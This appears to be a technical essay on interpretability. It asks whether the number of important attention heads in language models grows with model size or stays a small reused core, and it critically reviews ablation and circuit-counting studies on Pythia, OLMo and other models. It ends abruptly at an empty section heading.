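# Whether strong attention heads multiply or get reused as language models grow

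## What a strong attention head is, and what could happen to it as models grow

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Almost all are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which attention blocks move information from one token to another and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Each attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head selects earlier tokens and adds information from them to the model's running representation of the text. Some of the smallest models that researchers study have a few dozen heads, while models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) often have about a thousand.

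Only a minority of those heads do work that researchers can identify. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), which masked the heads tied to functions such as retrieval, mathematics and logic, reports that each function depends on a small number of heads in models of different designs and sizes. Nobody has settled what happens to that minority as models grow. It could grow along with the model, stay a small core at every size, or take on more tasks per head. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, because the tests need access to a model's internals and many runs. The largest commercial models are far bigger, so any claim about them is an extrapolation.

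### How a head works

The usual description of a transformer comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes up through the layers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. They call this running total the residual stream.

A head starts by setting where it looks. It multiplies each token's vector $x$ by two learned matrices to get a query, $q = W_Q x$, and a key, $k = W_K x$. The better the query of the current token $i$ matches the key of an earlier token $j$, the more attention $i$ pays to $j$:

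$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128, and the softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. The head then computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each token, averages the values using the attention weights, and passes the average through an output projection, $W_O$, into the residual stream. Where a head attends is separable from what it writes, so it can attend to exactly the right tokens and still write something that has no effect on the answer.

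Elhage and colleagues also show that an attention layer's output is the sum of what each head would have produced alone. It therefore makes sense to remove one head and leave the others running, which is called ablation. Some researchers set the head's output to zero, as Xu (2026) does in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Others replace it with the head's average output over many prompts, because zeroing it can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use the average and report that their findings hold under other methods. A careful experiment also removes an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, since any damage will worsen a model's performance somewhat. Researchers call a small set of components a circuit when it reproduces most of the model's performance on a task.

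### The kinds of head that matter here

An induction head continues patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head finds the earlier "Ada", attends to the token after it, and makes "Lovelace" more likely. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the previous-token head marks each token with a record of the token before it, and the induction head then searches for a record that matches the current token. Standard single-layer models never form induction heads. Xu tested the dependence by removing eight previous-token heads from a 1-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell from an already low 4.05% to zero.

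Retrieval heads copy information from far back in a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced them using a test in which the experimenter hides one relevant sentence, the "needle", among irrelevant passages and asks a question about it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains that a head gets credit for a token when the model generates it and the head's strongest attention is on that same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies this way.

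Function-vector heads represent a task rather than a specific token. When a model reads "hot, cold; big, small; wet,", these heads output a compact representation of something like "give the opposite". Researchers can extract that representation and add it while the model processes a prompt with no examples, which gets the model to perform the task.

An attention sink is more a default behavior than a specialized function. Many heads place most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. In the three models Xu examined, each with about 1 billion active parameters, 54% to 78% of heads attended most to the first token. The attention that doesn't go to sinks is also distributed unevenly across heads, though less unevenly than importance measured by ablation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B direct their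 attention, and a third of the heads accounted for half of the non-sink attention. Far fewer heads usually ruin a given task when removed, so a head's share of non-sink attention must be different from its importance.

### What counts as strong

A strong head, then, is a head that passes a stated test of importance for a stated function. Researchers use three kinds of test.

The test of a head's strength that takes the least compute uses its attention pattern. Xu measures selectivity, which is the attention a head gives to the position its function requires, divided by the attention each other position would get if attention were spread evenly over them. In a text of 256 tokens, a head that puts 40% of its attention on the one correct token has a selectivity of about 100. Another kind of test measures how much performance drops when heads are removed. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not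 Scale*, removes heads one at a time, starting with those whose removal does the most damage, and counts how many must be removed before 80% of performance is lost (heads-to-80%).

The remaining kind scores a head by its contribution to the model's output. Each head adds its output to a shared total, so one can calculate how much that output raises the score of the correct next token. To compute the function-vector score, Yin and Steinhardt record a head's average output on prompts with good examples. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, insert the recorded output, and measure how much this restores the correct answer.

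These tests often disagree, and the reasons are worth having in hand before looking at any count.

A pattern test measures where a head attends but ignores what the head writes. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scores 0.85 out of 1 for attending to the right place in a repeated sequence but only 0.20 for directly promoting the token it attends to. The head helps with translation, and they guess that later layers have to finish processing its output. Whether it counts as a strong induction head therefore depends on whether the test measures attention or direct contribution.

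Removing heads one at a time can also mislead, because when several heads share a job, one that belongs to the circuit can look unimportant. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a code word planted earlier in a simple story, and found four heads in the first layer that attend to the code word 42 to 95 times as much as they would if their attention were spread evenly. Removing only the least selective of the four lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%. Removing all four lowered it to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from the same layer did no harm.

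Whether a head counts as strong depends as much on the function chosen as on the test used. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, using two measures that both go by the name "in-context learning". The first was few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model does a task correctly after ten examples in the prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt this accuracy no more than removing random heads, once they spared the heads that also ranked high as function-vector heads. The second, older measure was the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the small models.

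Finally, a test can be too narrow to catch every head that performs the function it is meant to detect. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads with a large causal effect that look like induction heads on prompts with examples but do not behave like them on random repeated tokens, the standard induction test. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes a similar problem with the retrieval score, which measures word-for-word copying and can miss heads that retrieve by meaning.

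### Parameters and heads are different quantities

Bigger models usually have more heads, but designers choose the number of heads separately from the number of parameters. The clearest case is Pythia, a set of open models used in much of the research on this question. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained its eight sizes on the same data in the same order so that others could study the effect of scale.

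| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Head width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 128 |

Pythia 1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia 410M but two thirds fewer attention heads. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B have the same number of heads. The mismatch between parameter count and head count can be greater across model families. The largest GPT-2 has 1.6 billion parameters and 1,200 heads, which is more heads than Pythia 6.9B has.

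The number of parameters in an attention layer is proportional to the width of the model times the number of heads times the width of each head, so a designer can halve the number of heads and double their width while keeping the same number of parameters. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) made this trade in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, building 3-billion-parameter models with 32, 16 or 8 heads in each layer that attends to the full text. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, complicates the count further.

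Even where the number of heads rises steadily, it grows more slowly than the number of parameters. In the series that Olsson and colleagues studied, parameters increased a thousandfold, from 13 million to 13 billion, while the total number of heads increased fiftyfold, from 32 to 1,600.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model has 144 heads, 6 of which are strong for some function. That number is realistic, since Xu found 3 to 6 induction heads, depending on the cut-off, in a model of that size. Now suppose the model grows to 1,024 heads, as Pythia does between 160M and 6.9B parameters.

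Under the dedicated-heads hypothesis, larger models use additional heads for a function, or new heads for new functions. In the simplest version, a constant share of heads performs the function, so 6 of 144 heads (4.2%) in a small model would become about 43 of 1,024 in a larger one. Under the stable-core hypothesis, roughly the same small number of heads performs the function at every size. Reuse across tasks also predicts that small number, but with each head used for more tasks.

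| Hypothesis | Strong heads for the function, of 1,024 | Share of all heads | Tasks per strong head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated heads, constant share | about 43 | 4.2% | unchanged |
| Stable core | about 6 | 0.6% | no prediction |
| Reuse across tasks | about 6 | 0.6% | more |

The actual count may well fall in between. If the larger model had 15 strong heads, the number would have more than doubled while the share fell to 1.5%, so a writer could truthfully report either growth or shrinkage.

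Counting the heads for one function can't distinguish a stable core from reuse. To do that, we need to check whether the same heads turn up across several tasks. Little overlap is expected by chance, especially in models with more heads. Two random sets of six heads would share 0.25 of a head on average in a model with 144 heads, and about 0.04 in a model with 1,024. A count for one function also can't rule out dedicated heads in the "new heads for new functions" form, because every function could keep its six heads while the number of functions grows.

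Pythia's unusual head counts help test whether the number of strong heads depends on parameter count itself. The 1B model has 128 heads. If strong heads multiplied in proportion to parameters, close to 40 of them should be strong. A constant share predicts 5 and a stable core predicts 6, which are too close to distinguish with this model.

Another possibility is that many of the added heads duplicate the work of others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared how heads in two Pythia models handle ambiguous words. It notes that the 410M model has 16 times as many heads as the 14M model, and that the functions of these heads may overlap. Duplicates would inflate a count based on attention patterns, but might not show up in a count based on removing one head at a time.

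### Three meanings of "reuse"

The word "reuse" covers three different claims in this literature, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Reuse across tasks means that one head contributes to several tasks within the same model. For example, the translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model also attends like an induction head on random repeated tokens.

Researchers also use "reuse" to mean that the same role recurs in separately trained models. Most of the models in these studies develop induction heads, for example. This does not show whether any one head does more, and the heads that fill the role can be in different positions in each model. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points. All six versions learned to recall the code word, but the ranking method selected a different set of heads in each. Even so, removing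 the heads in the first version's four positions also damaged the second version.

A larger model can inherit its attention heads if a developer builds it from a finished smaller model. One method is sparse upcycling, which duplicates the feed-forward blocks and has the new model use only a few of the copies for each token. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* reports that models derived from a base model, by this method or by further training for chat or long texts, use the same retrieval heads as the base. This is good evidence that later training leaves these heads in place. But the derived models started with the base model's heads and never had to develop their own, so the result is poor evidence for a stable core.

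## The case that larger models use more heads

The dedicated-heads hypothesis has two forms. Larger models may use more heads for each task, or they may have more specialized heads in total. The usual evidence for the first form comes from circuits in Pythia models, and the usual evidence for the second comes from a count in three small models. The number of heads rises with model size in both, but the way the researchers set up the second count explains most of its result.

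### More heads for the same task

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the 6.9B and 12B models because the search would have cost too much computing time. They used four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
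- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is".
- **Gendered pronouns:** follow "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".

Tigges and colleagues treat a model as a network in which every attention head and feed-forward block is a component, connected to the later components that read its output. They pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different right answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and John should receive it. They then use gradients to estimate how much performance would change if a given connection carried the signal from the corrupted prompt. This scores every connection in a fixed number of runs, whereas testing each one directly would take more runs as the model grew. Finally, they look for the smallest set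 of top-scoring connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance while all the others carry corrupted signals. These connections form the circuit, and its size is the number of components in it.

Circuit size increased with model size on all four tasks. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. In an appendix, Tigges and colleagues conclude that each role is spread across more heads as models grow.

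All the models except the smallest end up performing about equally well, so 80% of performance is roughly the same target for all of them. A harder target therefore can't explain the larger circuits.

With only five models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% test for chance, and only the one for greater-than does. All four correlations are positive, which helps, but they come from the same five models, so they aren't independent. A correlation also doesn't measure how steep the growth is. A circuit that grows from 20 components to 25 can have the same correlation with model size as one that grows from 20 to 200. Pythia's head count rises 21-fold over this range, from 48 to 1,024, so circuits could grow steadily and still use a shrinking share of the heads.

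Pythia 70M, the smallest model, is a poor starting point for measuring growth because it never learns indirect object identification. Tigges and colleagues drop it from their closer analysis of the task for that reason, but it still appears on their plot of circuit sizes for the task, where it has the fewest components. Its low count strengthens the correlation between model size and circuit size, but it isn't evidence of how a working circuit grows.

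A bigger problem is that the counts mix heads with feed-forward blocks. Pythia 70M has 6 feed-forward blocks and Pythia 2.8B has 32, so a circuit that used every block would gain 26 components with no extra heads. This matters most for subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns, where Tigges and colleagues say that feed-forward blocks contribute most and heads contribute little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts the two kinds separately and finds that feed-forward blocks make up the vast majority of the components shared by circuits for different tasks. A count of heads alone would be a much better test of whether heads multiply.

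The search may also favor larger circuits in larger models. It starts with a range from one connection to 5% of all connections. The number of possible connections rises roughly with the square of the number of components, so the upper limit rises nearly 400-fold from Pythia 70M to 2.8B. If a small model's circuit needed more than 5%, the limit would make it look smaller than it was, unless the search then widened its range. The search also repeatedly halves the range, which finds the smallest circuit only if adding connections never hurts performance. Otherwise, it can settle on a circuit that is too large, and a wider range leaves more room for that error. It is hard to say how much either effect matters in practice.

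The appendix's claim about roles needs a different kind of count. For Pythia 160M, Tigges and colleagues did work out which heads do what in indirect object identification. They found 14 heads:

- four that copy the right name
- three that steer those four away from the repeated name
- three induction heads
- one previous-token head
- three that lower the scores of names already in the prompt

To show that more heads take on the same roles as models grow, one would have to repeat this tally at each size and compare the counts for each role. The total number of components can't show this. Tigges and colleagues report one difference in roles. The circuits in larger models include heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, and the 160M circuit has none. This is mild evidence that larger models add a role for the same task, not that they add heads to an existing role.

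The choice of tasks also limits the result. Small models can already do all four, and larger ones hardly do them better. If a larger model uses more heads on a task without performing better, the additional heads may be spares. More heads would presumably be most useful on tasks that only large models can do, but a study that includes Pythia 70M can't use those tasks. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks may show different trends. They also note that they studied a single model family, which matters because Venkatesh compared six models and found that the design of the attention layer is a better predictor of how widely a circuit spreads than the number of parameters.

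### Evidence from models of up to 72 billion parameters

A more recent study, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), avoids several of these problems because it counts only heads and includes much larger models. It examines how a model's own answer affects its next one. The researchers compare two versions of a conversation, one where the model has answered "Yes" and one where it has answered "No", and measure how much the next answer shifts. They use half of the data to rank heads by their estimated contribution to the shift. On the other half, they insert the outputs of the top ten heads from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation and measure how much of the shift this reproduces.

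| Instruction-tuned models | Share of the effect that the top ten heads carry |
|---|---|
| Three smallest models | 1.06–1.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.24 |
| 7–9 billion parameters | 0.41–0.79 |
| 70–72 billion parameters | 0.28–0.40 |

In the small models, the top ten heads account for more than the entire effect, because the remaining heads push in the opposite direction. In the largest models, the top ten account for about a third. Ten random heads never account for more than 0.10 of the effect. This is the strongest evidence here that a function takes more heads in larger models, and one of the few results on heads in models far larger than 7 billion parameters.

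It still falls well short of growth in proportion to the model. A 70-billion-parameter model typically has several thousand heads. If all of them contributed equally, ten would account for less than 1% of the effect, so a share of about a third is still very concentrated. We also can't tell from a fixed set of ten how many heads the larger models would need to reach, say, 80% of the effect. It could be 40 or 400. This is also only one behavior, and it may not be typical.

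### Why a task might need more heads

Larger models may use more heads because a single head can change the output only by a limited amount. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how models classify sentences using made-up labels. The prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence with the examples and copy the matching label.

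The attention of a single one of those 90 heads is often enough to separate the two classes. But no head directly adds more than 0.2 natural-log units to the answer's score. A margin of 1.3, which makes the right label about 3.7 times as likely as the wrong one, therefore takes at least seven heads. Gao and Gao also amplified a few of the heads, but those could not replace the rest.

If larger models reach larger margins and the limit on each head stays the same, they would need more heads for the same task, even though one head could work out the answer. It is an open question whether the limit stays the same, because a larger model's heads could have stronger outputs. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of head in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so heads can be compared across model sizes, but this finding doesn't settle the question.

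Chance could also produce more heads of the same kind. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained very small transformers on synthetic tasks that depend on attending to the right few positions. Models with more heads consistently ended with lower loss (prediction error). The proposed explanation is that each head has an independent chance of learning the right pattern, so with more heads, at least one is more likely to learn it.

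The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each of $H$ heads finds the pattern with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^H, \qquad \text{expected number} = pH.$$

The expected number of heads that learn the pattern rises in proportion to $H$, as a constant share predicts. This assumes that heads learn independently, but they all train against the same loss. Once one head has learned the pattern and the model's errors have dropped, the training signal for the others to learn it is weaker. The experiment supports the claim that having more heads helps at least one learn the pattern, but it is weaker evidence of how many do. The models also got wider as they gained heads, so some of the improvement could have come from the additional parameters.

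Developers can also multiply heads by copying layers during training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter model that began with four layers and grew by duplicating layers. The copies then trained separately. The twelve heads with the strongest induction pattern in the final model all descend from four heads in the original.

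This result doesn't directly demonstrate that strong heads multiply, because the count of twelve comes from the researchers' decision to select the top 2% of the model's heads. It does show that copies of an induction head can remain induction heads through further training. But a model of ordinary design, trained at full depth from the start, showed no similar repetition across layers, so this isn't how heads usually multiply, if they do.

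### More specialized heads in total

Even if each task kept its few heads, a larger model could use more heads overall by doing more things. There is some evidence that additional heads are worth having. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) trained models with different numbers of heads and found that the loss closely follows a curve of the form

$$L(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c,$$

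where $n$ is the number of heads and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. The loss keeps falling as heads are added, but by less each time, and the same shape appears at several model sizes. So the extra heads aren't all idle. They also bring extra parameters with them, however, and a lower loss could mean that the model does its existing tasks slightly better. To show that more heads specialize, someone has to classify them.

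Xu reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialized work, regardless of model size. If that held generally, the number of specialized heads would grow in proportion to the total number of heads. The figure comes from three of the seven models Xu studied: a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. The seven range from the 51-million-parameter model that recalls code words to OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any given token.

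Xu starts by measuring how much a head's output varies with the text. For each head, Xu collects its outputs at the same position in 2,000 texts and works out how many independent directions they span. If $p_i$ is the share of the total squared size of the outputs that lies along direction $i$, the measure is

$$PR = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

A head whose output is the same regardless of the text has a $PR$ of about 1. In the 51-million-parameter model, the $PR$ of the four heads that recall the code word rose from about 2 to about 22 within 400 training steps, as they began to respond to which code word the text contained. Xu adds up the amount by which each head's $PR$ exceeds 1 throughout training, counting each doubling of the training data equally, and ranks the heads by the total. Heads whose output stays varied rank higher, and the ranking requires no information about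 any task.

Next, Xu checks whether the high-ranking heads fit one of six attention patterns. A head might attend to the previous token, the current token, the first token, an earlier copy of the current token, the token after such a copy, or the few tokens shortly before the current one. To count as specialized, a head must have a selectivity of at least 30 for one of these patterns. The study later tests particular groups of heads by ablation, but the 17–19% figure is based only on the ranking and the patterns.

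| Model | Total heads | Heads classified | Highest possible share | Heads that fit a pattern | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style 124M | 144 | top 30 | 20.8% | 28 | 19.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | top 30 | 20.8% | 27 | 18.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | top 80 | 20.8% | 65 | 16.9% |

The main objection is that Xu's method capped the share of heads that could count as specialized, as the middle of the table shows. Xu classified only the top 30 heads in each of the two smaller models and the top 80 in Pythia 410M, choosing 80 to match the proportion. No model could have scored above 20.8%, even if all its heads were specialized. Most of the classified heads fit a pattern, as one would expect of heads picked for their varied outputs, so all three shares landed a little below the cap. A model would have scored under 15% only if fewer than 72% of its classified heads had fit a pattern.

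The result depends heavily on the cut-off. If Xu had used the top 30 in every model, Pythia 410M would have had 27 specialized heads, the same as Pythia 160M, and its share would have been 7%. That would look like a stable core. If Xu had classified every head, the shares would have been much higher. Attending to the first token is one of the six patterns, and at least 70% of all heads in Pythia 410M meet the threshold for it. In the 124-million-parameter model, 29 heads (20.1%) meet it, and none of them are among the top 30. Adding them to the 28 already counted gives 57 heads, or 40% of the model. A complete count therefore gives at least 40% in one model and at least 70% in the other, so the share does not look constant.

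One could reply that an attention sink is a default behavior and shouldn't count as specialization. But taking first-token heads out of the original counts breaks the pattern as well. The shares become about 19% in the 124M model, about 15% in Pythia 160M and a little under 12% in Pythia 410M. (Xu's tables disagree by one head for each of the Pythia models, which shifts those two shares by less than one percentage point.)

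The range of sizes is also narrower than claimed. Xu describes the share as constant across an eightfold range, but 410 million parameters is only 3.3 times 124 million. An eightfold range would have to start at the 51-million-parameter model, which isn't part of this count. The models counted have only two different numbers of heads, 144 and 384.

Xu gives a reason for drawing the line near a fifth of the heads. When the heads are ranked by total score, the scores drop quickly and then level off. The bend comes at 30 heads in the 124M model, 23 in Pythia 160M and 70 in Pythia 410M, or 16% to 21% of each model's heads. This is better evidence for growth than the 17–19% figure because it doesn't depend on the 20.8% limit. Between the two Pythia models, the number of heads before the bend triples while the total number of heads grows 2.7 times. But the bend separates heads with varied outputs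 from the rest, and a head with varied outputs may not do anything useful. Xu later selects the top 18% of heads by default in other models, so specialized heads counted within that selection can make up at most 18% of the total.

This count also doesn't show that larger models give new heads to new functions. The six patterns are the same for every model, so a head that does something else doesn't count as specialized. Most of the additional classified heads in Pythia 410M are of kinds that Pythia 160M already has, attending to the previous token (from 9 to 25), the first token (from 6 to 20) or the current token (from 11 to 18). If the larger model had developed a function that the smaller one lacked, the heads responsible could easily be among the 15 that Xu left unclassified.

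### A second count

Xu's main answer to the worry about cut-offs is a separate count that doesn't rank the heads first. Xu checks every head and counts those whose selectivity for the induction pattern is above a noise floor, which is set for each model using attention to random positions. The result falls in the same range as before in Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but not in the three larger models. The head counts below are calculated from the shares Xu reports.

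| Model | Total heads | Heads above the noise floor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 26 | 18.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 71 | 18.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 25.8% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 4.7% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 70 | 27.3% |

Xu calls the agreement in the first two models strong evidence that the share is a real property of them. That seems to overstate the evidence, since the two counts measure different things. The earlier count covered six patterns, and in Pythia 160M only two of the heads it classified were induction heads. The new count covers only induction and includes 26 heads, most of which attend to the right place only slightly more than chance. Far fewer heads pass Xu's stricter test. Two different sets of heads could both make up 18% of a model by coincidence, and that is plausible with only two models.

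Because of the other three models, Xu claims only that the share is constant within a model family and a range of sizes. Even within Pythia, this holds for only two of the three models. Pythia 1B is larger than Pythia 410M but has far fewer heads, and it has fewer than half as many heads above the noise floor. So in this family, the number of heads above the floor follows the total number of heads much more closely than the number of parameters. Outside the family, the total doesn't predict the number above the floor. OLMo 1B and OLMoE both have 256 heads, but OLMoE has nearly six times as many above the floor.

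## The case that a small core does the job at every size

Xu's stricter test requires a head to have a selectivity of at least 50 for the induction pattern. Xu then removed the heads that passed and found that between 3 and 11 heads account for almost all of each model's ability to continue a repeated pattern. This result is the most direct evidence for the stable-core hypothesis.

The hypothesis is also plausible on its face. Finding an earlier token and copying what followed it is the same task in a large model as in a small one. One head can do it, so the task doesn't require more heads when a larger model has them.

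### A handful of induction heads

The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random token A followed by a random token B, and later a second A, after which the correct next token is B. In most models, Xu also removed an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers for comparison.

| Model | Total heads | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
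|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style 124M | 144 | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0% | not reported |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0% | 1.30% |

Every model lost more than 90% of its accuracy. Pythia 160M is missing from Xu's list of circuit sizes, but removing two of its 144 heads also lowered its accuracy sharply, from 4.7% to 0.05%.

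Three of the six heads in the first row are induction heads, and the other three are previous-token heads. Removing any one of the induction heads lowered the score by 5 to 10 points, while removing any one of the previous-token heads lowered it by a point at most. This is why Xu's count for this model ranges from three to six.

The starting accuracies are very low. OLMo 1B went from 20 right answers out of 2,000 to one. Even 20 is far better than guessing, because B could be any of about 10,000 tokens, but these models usually fail the test.

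Pythia 1B may also be better at induction than its score suggests. As a control for a looser cut-off, Xu removed 11 random heads from the model, leaving the induction heads alone, in each of nine random draws. Accuracy rose to 36% in one draw and averaged 8% in the other eight, compared with 4% in the intact model. Xu couldn't find the cause, but presumably some of the non-induction heads were interfering. If so, an accuracy near zero doesn't prove that the remaining heads can't do induction at all.

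In OLMoE, removing random heads did most of the damage that removing the four induction heads did. Xu's explanation is that the layers involved contain many other heads that help with induction. If so, the circuit has more than four heads. The gap was much wider on ordinary web text, where removing the four heads reduced accuracy on repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

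### The eleven heads of Pythia 410M

Pythia 410M has the largest of these circuits, and Xu found it only on the third attempt. Xu first removed the six heads ranked highest by varied output, and accuracy fell from 3.7% to 2.1%. Most of those six attended to the current or previous token. On the second attempt, Xu removed three heads whose strongest or second-strongest pattern was induction, which left accuracy at 0.85%.

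Some induction remained because the first two attempts had missed some of the heads, not because the larger model does induction in a weaker, more diffuse way that no small set of heads captures. Xu measured the induction selectivity of all 384 heads. Eleven passed the cut-off of 50, and only three of those had been in the top 30 of the ranking. Removing the heads with a selectivity of at least 100 left two right answers out of 2,000, and removing all eleven left none.

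Each of the eleven heads is weaker than the best heads of the 124M model. Their highest selectivity is 203, compared with 681 in the smaller model. (Xu's printed formula limits selectivity to about 255 in a 256-token text. Since 681 exceeds that limit, Xu must have divided by the average attention the head actually gives to each other token. On that reading, 681 means that about 73% of the head's attention goes to the right token, and 203 means about 44%.) Xu concludes that the larger model spreads the same total induction over more heads.

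This result seems to weaken the case for a stable core. Pythia 410M is about three times the size of the 124M model and has roughly two to four times as many induction heads, as the dedicated-heads hypothesis predicts. But the two models also differ in design and training data, so size may not explain the difference. Removing eleven heads is also a large change to a model that gets only 74 answers right to begin with, and Xu reports no random-head control for this experiment, so some of the loss could be general damage.

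### Whether the count really lags behind the number of heads

Xu describes the circuit size as sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the total number of heads. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B give the fairest test because they share their training data and general design. Eleven of 384 heads is 2.9%, and three of 128 is 2.3%. Going by Pythia 410M, the hypotheses make quite different predictions for Pythia 1B:

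- growth in proportion to parameters: about 27 heads
- a fixed core: 11 heads
- a constant share of heads: 3 or 4 heads

Pythia 1B has 3 induction heads. The number clearly doesn't follow the number of parameters, but within the Pythia family a constant share of heads fits much better than a constant number. This comparison calls for caution because Pythia 1B's heads are four times as wide, so each may be able to do more, and because its count rises to 6 or 11 under looser cut-offs.

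The claim that the number of induction heads grows sublinearly therefore rests mostly on OLMo 1B and OLMoE, where the share is 1.2% and 1.6%. A different developer trained both models on different data, and OLMoE also uses only some of its parameters for each token. Any of these differences could change the number of induction heads.

The five models together don't settle the question either. If we count six heads for the 124M model, the circuits contain 27 of the models' 1,168 heads, or 2.3%. The table compares each model's count with 2.3% of its heads and with the average of 5.4 heads per model.

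| Model | Induction heads | Constant share predicts | Constant number predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style 124M | 6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Predicting a constant share of heads is off by 1.9 heads on average, and predicting a constant number is off by 2.5. That difference means very little, because the counts are small and retraining the same model can shift them by a head or two. Across the six versions of the 51-million-parameter model, Xu's ranking identified between four and six heads for recalling the code word. Models with thousands of heads would provide a better test, because a 2.3% share would be easy to tell apart from a fixed handful.

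### Previous-token heads

The number of previous-token heads looks steadier. Eight heads in Pythia 1B, nine in OLMo 1B and eight in OLMoE have previous-token attention as their strongest pattern, with a selectivity of at least 100. Pythia 1B has only half as many heads as the other two, so a constant number fits better here than a constant share. But all three models use about 1 billion parameters per token, so they can't show whether the number stays constant as models grow. Xu's broader count of these heads nearly tripled between Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, which is evidence against a constant number, though the number of heads classified also nearly tripled.

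Removing the previous-token heads destroys induction in OLMo 1B, as it does in Pythia 1B, and lowers accuracy in OLMoE from 4.80% to 0.30%. Xu lists the same control accuracies for these experiments as for the removal of induction heads, even though the two sets of heads differ in size and are partly in different layers. Xu may have reused the controls from one set of experiments for the other.

In Pythia 1B, the three induction heads and the eight previous-token heads don't overlap, and removing either set destroys induction. Induction therefore depends on at least 11 of the model's 128 heads, or 8.6%. The three induction heads do the final lookup, so a core of three fairly describes that step but understates how many heads the whole function needs.

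Xu also notes that each of the three smaller models has a single, extremely selective previous-token head, with a selectivity of 27,776 in the 124M model, 81,792 in Pythia 160M and 23,634 in Pythia 410M. These heads give about 99% or more of their attention to the previous token. Xu suggests that every model may compress this job into one nearly perfect head. The larger models don't fit that suggestion very well. OLMo 1B has one head far ahead of the rest, at 10,477, but Pythia 1B has two above a million, and OLMoE has three between 2,000 and 5,200.

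### A small number with changing members

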